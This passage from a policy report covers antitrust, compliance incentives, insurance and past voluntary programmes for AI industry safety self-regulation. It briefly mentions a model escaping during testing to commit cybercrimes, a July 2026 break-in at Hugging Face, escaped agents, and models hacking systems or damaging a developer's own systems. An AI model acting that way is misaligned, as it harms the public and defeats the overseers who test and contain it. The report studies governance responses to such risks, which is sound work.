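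Finally, Congress can recognise a self-regulator in statute. The protection then depends on the powers it grants and how closely a public agency supervises their use. The table shows roughly how each form of approval would affect the three agreements.

| Approval | Sharing test methods | Agreeing to withhold models | Shutting out non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public endorsement | No immunity, but little risk | No immunity | No immunity |
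| Review letter | Probably favourable | Probably unfavourable | Almost certainly unfavourable |
| Registration under the 1993 Act | Rule of reason and limited damages | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |
| Section 708 agreement | A defence | A defence, if the government finds it necessary | Possible in theory, but very hard to justify |
| Self-regulator in statute | Protected within its powers | Protected if the statute allows it and an agency supervises | Protected if the statute requires membership |

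All of these protections apply only under US law. The European Commission enforces its own rules on agreements between competitors, and a US waiver would not bind it.

### FINRA, the model for SAFA

Stan reported that SAFA's planners modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded mainly by the brokerage firms it regulates, that writes rules, inspects firms and punishes violations. On paper this resembles what the AI companies want, but most of FINRA's power comes from federal law.

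In 1938 Congress let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Joining was voluntary, but the law let members deny non-members the discounts they gave one another. Without that permission, refusing those discounts would have looked much like Alder, Birch and Cedar's treatment of Dogwood. Even so, some firms stayed out, and the SEC had to regulate them directly. In 1983 Congress required nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join an association. FINRA took over as the brokers' association in 2007.

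This legal duty makes expulsion serious. A brokerage firm that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public. If SAFA expelled a developer, the developer would lose its certificate and perhaps some customers, but it could still release its next model immediately.

Government supervision matters just as much. FINRA has to submit most new rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules or remove its officers.

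Courts have limited what private regulators can do to firms without government supervision. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange, which was registered under federal law, ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a nonmember dealer in Texas, without giving the dealer a hearing or reasons. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, noting that the SEC had no power to review such decisions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution doesn't let a private body exercise such power unsupervised.

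SAFA reportedly lacks both of the supports that FINRA relies on. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the current plan is reportedly for SAFA to operate independently, although some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government. No law requires any developer to join. SAFA can copy FINRA's rulebook and inspections, but it would need an act of Congress to have the same power over its members.

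### The dispute over a waiver

The current uncertainty began in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. The guidelines had described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rival efforts remained.

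The market-share zone would have been little use to AI developers. If four companies each had a quarter of the market, any two that cooperated would already have 50%. A safety programme works better when it covers more of the market, but that also takes it further outside the zone. Developers could still have learned from the guidelines how the agencies would analyse their plans.

In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The comment period closed in May, and they had issued no replacement by the summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, suggested a 25% limit for joint research, which would also exclude most combinations of leading developers.

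On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down together and asked the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). His proposals went beyond conversations. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists possible limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI. These would restrict what companies produce, so a waiver for talks would not cover them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as seeking a "broad" exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This differs from the narrow waiver Amodei requested, perhaps because the companies asked for more in private than he did in public, or because Law360 was counting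 the slowdown as well as the talks.

OpenAI sees less need to wait. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said that the work could begin without an exemption or legislation. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Chris Lehane compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The comparison supports sharing tests and incident reports. It supports agreed delays less well, because a public regulator can ground an aircraft without manufacturers having to agree among themselves.

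Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is suspicious of requests for exemptions, and Fladgate quotes his warning that they could look like "moat digging". But he also attacked the withdrawal of the old guidelines, saying it had left businesses "in the dark". These positions are consistent because guidance would explain how the law applies to everyone, while an exemption would suspend it for a few companies.

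### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable.

Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call within hours. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior staff at several developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but they accept that a company may slow down alone and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

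That is a fair account of the law, but the plaintiffs may have more difficulty with the facts. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", which is an opinion about what the industry should do. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies committed themselves to something and that subscribers were harmed as a result. A delay by one company wouldn't be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that he presented this as a step the company had taken on its own. Private messages between the companies could change this assessment, if any exist and the plaintiffs obtain them.

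The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and send its part to arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November a federal judge refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would have been illegal.

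### What antitrust experts prefer

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation between AI companies needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Several recommended review letters. One thought a standards organisation could work within existing law, and another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly. The Chamber chose the experts and did not publish how many replied, so their opinions are informed but weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks.

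Opponents' best argument against an exemption is that Congress might write it badly and find it hard to repeal, whereas agencies can change guidance more easily. One respondent also warned against letting agencies accept less competition in exchange for safety. The respondent argued that such trade-offs are beyond the agencies' remit and expertise, and that accepting safety as a justification could lead them to accept many other social and economic aims.

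Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who brought the September lawsuit. Felstead therefore sees merit in a draft law that would exempt exchanges of information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 law for cybersecurity threats. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff takes a similar approach to data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson reported in September that their proposal had been added to a defence bill. Neither proposal would clearly protect an agreed delay.

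A statute that required the delay would avoid the antitrust problem. Companies that waited because the law required it would not be conspiring. Congress might not pass such a statute, however. In November Amodei proposed a possible legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor.

### How much the uncertainty deters cooperation

Legal risk can stop a worthwhile agreement even if the companies would probably win in court. In the four-developer example near the start of this report, each developer gains 6 if they all run safety tests. Suppose the agreement is certain to attract a lawsuit that costs each company 2 to defend. Each also has a 5% chance of losing and owing 90 in damages, because the court triples the actual loss of 30.

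| Legal position | Expected legal cost to each company | Gain left from the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages, 5% chance of losing | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Actual damages only, 5% chance of losing | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Triple damages, but guidance cuts the chance of losing to 2% | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Either limited damages or clearer guidance would be enough to save the agreement here, without an exemption.

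Antitrust uncertainty has not stopped developers from cooperating on tests. After the agencies withdrew their guidelines, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and three companies began to plan SAFA. If antitrust risk seriously deterred this kind of work, developers would probably have waited for a waiver before doing at least some of it.

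An antitrust waiver may not be enough to make developers agree to delays. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and no such agreement has followed. Antitrust law is one plausible reason, but companies also fear losing customers and doubt that their rivals would really stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no developer paused, and a waiver would not have changed their commercial incentives. A company that dislikes common rules can also use antitrust risk as an excuse.

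The uncertainty is most likely to affect the design of programmes. Lawyers will advise companies to share methods, keep decisions separate and leave out penalties. Companies can easily defend such programmes legally, but they can also ignore them without consequence.

### How approval can protect the largest companies

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that smaller companies and some lawmakers worry an antitrust waiver would strengthen the market leaders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would put new companies out of business before they could compete.

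The cost of testing alone is a modest barrier. Brundage and colleagues give $600,000 as the upper estimate for a basic audit. A developer with $50 million in revenue would spend 1.2% of it on one audit at that price. Delay can cost more. If the same developer spends $10 million a month and has no other product to sell, a 90-day wait costs it about $30 million. A large company can rely on revenue from its existing products while it waits.

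Control over the criteria is the more serious concern. aicentral notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can pass. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar require every developer to be able to cut off users who misuse a model. Dogwood publishes its models for anyone to download, so it has no way to comply. The rule might be reasonable for a model that can help build a biological weapon, but for a much weaker model it would mostly protect the three members from a cheap competitor.

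Companies have misused safety standards to block competing products. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a fire safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. An antitrust exemption for all votes on safety standards might have left the plastic conduit maker with no remedy.

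The risk of entrenchment is smallest when approval covers test methods and incident reports, since sharing these doesn't restrict anyone's sales. For such work, a review letter and registration under the 1993 Act are probably enough. An agreement that delays model releases or affects non-members needs much closer public control. A government that approves such an agreement should publish the criteria, let outsiders appeal and set an expiry date, as section 708 does.

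## What makes members comply

A programme that leaves out formal penalties, on its lawyers' advice, can still make cheating expensive. A member has a financial reason to comply when:

cost of complying ≤ (chance of being caught × loss if caught) + extra gain from complying

The extra gain from complying includes only benefits that a member cheating in secret would miss, such as the savings from finding a fault early. A member that cheats keeps its safety certificate until someone catches it, so losing the certificate counts as part of the loss if caught.

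Suppose complying would cost Alder $20 million, being caught not complying would cost it $50 million, and complying has no benefit other than avoiding that loss. Alder should comply only if the chance of being caught is at least 40%, because 40% of $50 million is $20 million. If the tests also saved Alder $5 million by finding faults early, a 30% chance would be enough.

With weak checks, the programme would not deter Alder from cheating, even if the penalty stayed at $50 million. If Alder has a 10% chance of being caught, cheating has an expected cost of only $5 million but saves $20 million, so exposure would have to cost $200 million to deter it. A penalty can also be too small for any level of checking to work. If exposure costs $15 million, Alder saves money by cheating even when it is certain to be caught, so better audits alone would not deter it.

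A breach also has to be found and reported before the programme can act on it. If auditors find 70% of breaches and report 80% of those they find, and the programme acts on 70% of reports, it acts on only about 39% of all breaches.

Running a test is usually much cheaper than acting on a bad result. If Alder would lose $1 billion by holding back a model for three months, and has a 40% chance of being caught if it releases the model anyway, being caught would have to cost it more than $2.5 billion to make release the more expensive choice on average. Members will therefore probably be more reliable about running the tests than about holding back models that fail them.

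Complying with the White House accord may take its signatories very little extra effort, since they were already taking some of its steps. They may therefore comply even without a penalty for breaking it, but their compliance will change little. The accord would require more effort, and achieve more, if the new auditors looked deeper than the existing evaluators do.

### Penalties and rewards

A voluntary body can apply some penalties itself, while others depend on customers, insurers or legislators. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

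| Penalty or reward | Who applies it | How fast it bites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer pressure | Other members' executives and engineers | Days | Rivals may tolerate a fault they share |
| Published ratings | The programme or an outside tester | Days or weeks after a test | Buyers may not care |
| Suspension or expulsion | The programme's board | Weeks or months, if the member gets a hearing | Expulsion ends the checks on that member |
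| Contractual fines | The programme, or a court if the member won't pay | Weeks if the member has paid a deposit, otherwise possibly years | Courts may refuse to enforce an excessive sum |
| Loss of shared threat information | The programme or its members | At once | The member's users become less safe |
| Insurance terms | The insurer | Usually at the next renewal | Insurers offer little cover for AI catastrophes |
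| Purchasing rules | Each customer, including governments | At the next contract | Customers need another supplier |
| Threat of law | Legislators and regulators | Months or years | A new law also burdens members that complied |

Peer pressure works best when one member's behaviour can hurt the others. Suppose a new law would cost each of six members $100 million, and cheating by one of them makes the law five percentage points more likely. Cheating then raises that member's expected costs by $5 million and the other five's by $25 million in total, so they have good reason to confront it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that peer pressure is the main force behind the US nuclear industry's safety reviews, though it is backed by a federal regulator that can revoke licences. AI developers face a weaker threat of federal regulation while the President opposes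 new rules.

Fines would be quicker to collect if each member paid a deposit to a third party when it joined. The members would still have to choose the amount carefully, because American courts generally enforce a sum agreed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, but not if its purpose is to punish. The harm from a skipped safety test is very hard to estimate.

Cutting off a member's access to threat information is a fast penalty but a poor one for most breaches. If Cedar doesn't hear about a new way to bypass safeguards, attackers can use it against Cedar's customers. It is also unclear whether existing programmes would cut members off. Felstead notes that the Frontier Model Forum has published very little about how its members share information. He also suggests that developers could pool computing power for safety work, which would help smaller ones. A programme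 could offer this to members in good standing and withdraw it from the rest without making anybody's users less safe.

Expulsion can backfire because it frees the member from the costs of complying. Suppose membership is worth $30 million a year to a developer called Cedar, and full compliance costs $20 million. If the programme tells Cedar to comply or leave, leaving would make it only $10 million a year worse off than complying. If membership were worth only $15 million, Cedar would save $5 million a year by leaving. In either case, if Cedar left, the programme's auditors could no longer examine its models.

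Suspension avoids some of this. The programme could take away Cedar's certificate and its vote on standards but keep the auditors' access and the duty to report incidents. Cedar could still resign, but if it stayed, it could regain its certificate and vote, and the programme would keep learning about its models. Expulsion makes more sense for a member that already blocks its auditors, since the programme has little access left to lose.

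### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company may break the law if it wins customers with a safety promise it doesn't keep. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the commission must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

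Suppose Birch's website says that an external auditor checks its safety controls, but Birch dismissed the auditor in March and never replaced it. The statement is false, reasonable customers would believe it, and a bank choosing a supplier would probably care, so the commission would have a strong case. If Birch had made the promise only in a private letter to the other members, it would have misled its rivals but probably no customers.

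The accord's wording gives the commission some basis for enforcement. The newsletter AI Central objects that the text uses "should" throughout, which reads more like advice than a promise. But the passages that The Western Journal reproduces include the line "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They also describe developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", which would help the commission argue that the companies were addressing buyers. Some commitments, including those of 3 December, would be much easier to enforce than others.

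| Commitment | Could the commission show a breach? |
|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Easily, since a company either has an auditor or doesn't |
| Have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | It could show that they don't exist, but hardly that they are too low |
| Run "robust internal controls" | With difficulty, because the accord doesn't define "robust" |
| Ensure that models do not hack systems in unintended ways | Perhaps; a company could reply that it promised controls, not perfect results |
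| "Aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 | Hardly ever, since the company need only show that it tried |

Another weakness of the dated commitments is that they appear in a White House statement, which CNA quotes, so a company could argue that it never made them to its customers. It would lose that argument if it repeated them on its own website. SAFA could also make vague promises easier to enforce by spelling out what its founders' public commitments require.

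Even a successful case may not cost the company much at first, because the commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted an order over broken privacy promises in 2012 and agreed seven years later to pay $5 billion for violating it. The Cato Institute asks whether the government would wait for a judgment or settlement before punishing a signatory of the accord, or impose sanctions in the meantime.

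On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission may compare what the companies told customers with what their models did. By early December it had announced no violation or enforcement action.

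The inquiry began before the companies signed the accord, so it doesn't test whether they keep the accord's promises. It could still weaken other checks, because developers may show evaluators less if they expect prosecutors to read the files. AI Central reported that the commission also planned to demand material from METR, which has examined several of the incidents. Ferguson, the commission's chairman, also sits on the White House task force that follows the accord's progress, so he would hear early about any signatory that had fallen behind.

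States can act without waiting for the commission. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that it advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A company that exaggerates its safety can therefore face state lawsuits even when the administration in Washington is friendly.

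Deception law has the perverse effect of discouraging specific promises, because a company can't break a promise it never made. A cautious lawyer would tell Birch to replace "an external auditor checks our controls every quarter" with "we value independent review". A programme can limit this by making every member publish the same specific statement as a condition of joining, but it can't make non-participants publish anything.

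### What a failed test could trigger

Members should agree in advance on the consequences of a failed test. The developer might have to tell the other members, fix the problem and retest, hold back the release, or stop developing the model. If members wait until a model fails to decide, the developer with the most to lose will be arguing its own case.

Existing promises to pause are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for its policy on pausing development. The company had promised to "pause development when necessary" and, as a last resort, to remove a model from the market, but it hadn't specified what would trigger either step. Without specified triggers, an auditor can't tell whether the company has broken its promise.

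Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing, one developer's failed evaluation would also have consequences for other developers. The proposal has four versions, each giving members a different reason to comply: public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a legal requirement.

Suppose Alder's model fails a safety evaluation. If Alder alone pauses for three months, it loses $1 billion, including $600 million that goes to Birch and Cedar when customers switch. If all three pause, customers can't switch among them, and each company loses $400 million.

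| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses alone | −$1 billion | +$300 million | +$300 million |
| All three pause | −$400 million | −$400 million | −$400 million |

The joint pause makes it $600 million cheaper for Alder to admit that its model failed. But it leaves Birch and Cedar each $700 million worse off than if Alder had paused alone, so they have a strong motive to dispute the result or demand an easier test. Members' interests may also differ for reasons unrelated to safety. If Cedar's next model is a year away, a pause costs it little and gives it time to catch up.

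If public pressure is the only enforcement, Alder faces the full $1 billion loss. A contract reduces that loss, but Birch and Cedar could refuse to honour it. A shared auditor takes the decision away from all three, provided they can't dismiss the auditor. A legal requirement is the hardest to escape, and it can bind developers that wouldn't have signed a contract.

A pause on releases is easier to check than a pause that also covers training. Anyone can see whether a developer has released a model, but it could continue training in its own data centres without being detected unless an auditor had reliable records of its computing. Members also need to agree on what ends a pause. Otherwise a developer could resume after a superficial fix, or its rivals could keep objecting to a good one.

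Developers sometimes pause alone. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately cited their own recent pauses when they called for tighter rules. Restraint thus gives a company some political credibility, a benefit of complying that may shrink when the public is paying less attention.

### When insurers would police developers

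An insurer that must pay for an accident has a reason to inspect a developer beforehand. It can refuse cover, charge more, or insist on particular safeguards. But an insured developer may take less care because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout analyses when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, although he says it did not fund the research.

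Trout argues that insurance can help most with rare disasters that harm people who aren't customers, since they can't punish a dangerous product by leaving. Lawsuits don't fully correct this, because a company can't pay more than it owns and so has little reason to worry about damage beyond that. Competition and overconfident founders make companies even less careful. One of his examples, which predates the broadly similar July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, is a model that gets out during testing and commits major cybercrimes.

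Insurers tend to put more effort into preventing losses under certain conditions:

- A few large policies cover the risk. Insurers pay most attention to policies above about $100 million.
- The law assigns liability clearly and strictly, so that developers pay even if they weren't careless. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help its client avoid blame, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damning information.
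- The insurer specialises in the industry. Trout prefers a mutual, which its policyholders own, because it benefits directly when they have fewer accidents.
- The insurer has few competitors. In a crowded market, rivals can undercut an insurer that has paid for safety research.

Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself. Most insurers would refuse to cover AI catastrophes, add many exclusions, or charge more than 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. He therefore wants the government to require insurance, but a requirement that covered many companies for small harms, with limits of about $100 million, would achieve little. Insurers would mostly wait for accidents and adjust their prices afterwards, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

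Trout favours a requirement that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that it doesn't own. Trout expects ordinary insurers to balk at policies much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten that, if the developers didn't, it would make insurers provide joint cover at higher prices.

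Insurance can support a shared programme more strongly when the policy is larger. Suppose an insurer charges 8% of the maximum payout, gives members that comply a 25% discount, and withdraws the discount from any member caught cheating. On a $300 million policy, the discount is worth $6 million. This raises Alder's loss if caught from $50 million to $56 million, and lowers the chance of being caught needed to deter it from 40% to about 36%. On a $2 billion policy, the discount is worth $40 million, and a 22% chance is enough. The insurer's own inspections could also make Alder more likely to be caught.

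Critics doubt that insurers can price the risk of a particular AI company when the technology is so new. Trout replies that insurers can require specific precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, and base prices on simple facts such as the scale of a company's operations. Pricing by scale might discourage reckless growth, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Requiring precautions is the better approach, provided someone knows which ones work.

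Insurers might lobby against wider liability, since it would cost them money. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. He accepts that private regulation could discourage governments from building their own expertise. He also acknowledges that insurers struggle more to reduce losses that somebody causes on purpose. An insurer can make a developer tighten its safeguards, but criminals adapt. Insurance is therefore better suited to escaped AI agents than to biological weapons, where most of the danger comes from deliberate misuse.

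A shared programme could make insurance a condition of membership without waiting for Congress. But if the premium were 8% of the coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year, and a developer that thought this too expensive could stay out.

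## What earlier voluntary programmes achieved

Companies have run voluntary safety programmes for decades, some with penalties and some without. In AI, two sets of pledges are old enough to judge. Programmes in chemicals, nuclear power and electricity have much longer records, and there is better evidence on whether they changed what their members did.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments included red-teaming, protection against theft and watermarking AI-generated pictures, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

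Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. One was whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point if the evidence was sufficient. The two agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

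The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Of the eight commitments, the companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, because it counts Palantir as 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Scores averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% for red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments, and only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations. Watermarking scored 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically.

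These scores measure public disclosure, which may differ from conduct. A company that has excellent security but keeps the details secret to protect against thieves would score zero for security. Companies can also score better than their conduct warrants. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average is best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm.

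The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, but the Forum's members might have done these things without the commitments. To tell whether the commitments had an effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or scores for similar companies that never signed.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as compliance. They also suggested that each company publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it had done. The 2026 accord requires neither. Its signatories could still publish such reports at the end of March 2027, which would be an easy way to show that the accord had made a difference.

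### How many companies kept the Seoul promise

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the latest full count, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight defaulters,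 including all three Chinese signatories.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a partial update, grading nine large developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven had signed the commitments at Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework more than two years after the summit.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their frameworks before the summit, so the pledge prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks, all from the other 17 signatories. Most of the best-known companies published, including all six that later signed the White House accord. Those that didn't are mostly smaller or less exposed to American and British opinion, which is consistent with embarrassment being the main penalty for not publishing.

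Publishing a framework is also a modest achievement if it commits the company to little. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done far better by adopting practices that other companies already used. Low scores are natural in a young field, and some of the criteria may not suit AI.

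The retreat from earlier promises is more worrying than the low marks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach dangerous limits. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter regulation, but Anthropic's policy does openly make some measures depend on what rivals do. The Seoul commitments let each company write its own standard, so a company can change its standard when it becomes burdensome.

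### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt. Together, those members made most of the industry's output.

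*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law made penalties risky.

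King and Lenox tested whether such a programme could work anyway. Some scholars expected members to free-ride, while others thought that regular meetings would shame the laggards, spread better values and pass on useful techniques. King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and industry.

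Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

Members could still have truthfully announced that their pollution was falling. Suppose a member cuts its emissions from 100 to 80 over ten years while similar non-members cut theirs from 100 to 65. Its own report would look like a success. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper that chemical plants in general were getting cleaner in those years, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Anyone who judges the White House accord by whether its signatories' safeguards improve risks the same mistake.

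Adjusting for size and industry doesn't remove every difference between members and non-members. A company might join because it plans to expand a toxic product line and expects criticism. Its pollution would rise after it joined, but the programme wouldn't be the cause.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied whether joining a voluntary programme affects pollution, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They relied on instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't directly affect how much a given plant pollutes. One set came from the firm's other plants. For example, if a firm owns plants in Ohio and Texas, conditions at the Texas plant may push the firm to join but shouldn't by themselves change what the Ohio plant releases. If Ohio plants whose owners joined for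 such reasons pollute more than similar plants elsewhere, membership is a likely cause. The method fails if trouble in Texas makes managers change how they run every plant.

On this estimate, membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. One possible reason is that the programme made companies look alike, so a poor performer had less to fear from critics. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen".

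The same two economists got a very different result for accidents, which membership reduced by about three per 100 plants a year, or roughly 70%. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. This time their instrument for membership was regulatory pressure over pollution, which could push a firm to join but shouldn't directly affect accidents at a particular plant.

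So the same programme, with the same members and no penalties, apparently made pollution worse but accidents much rarer. A plausible explanation is that companies bear more of the losses from accidents than from pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the losses from accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Neighbours bear most of the harm from legal releases of toxic chemicals. Members may have followed the safety codes because preventing accidents saved them money, and neglected the pollution code because they had less to gain from cutting releases.

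If that is right, a weak AI programme should be most effective against failures that hurt developers themselves, such as agents damaging the company's own systems, and least effective against harm to strangers, such as help with a weapon.

### What changed when outsiders had to certify members

The criticism had some effect. The Duke Chronicle reported that by 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member of Responsible Care had to be certified by an independent third party. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in reforming the programme.

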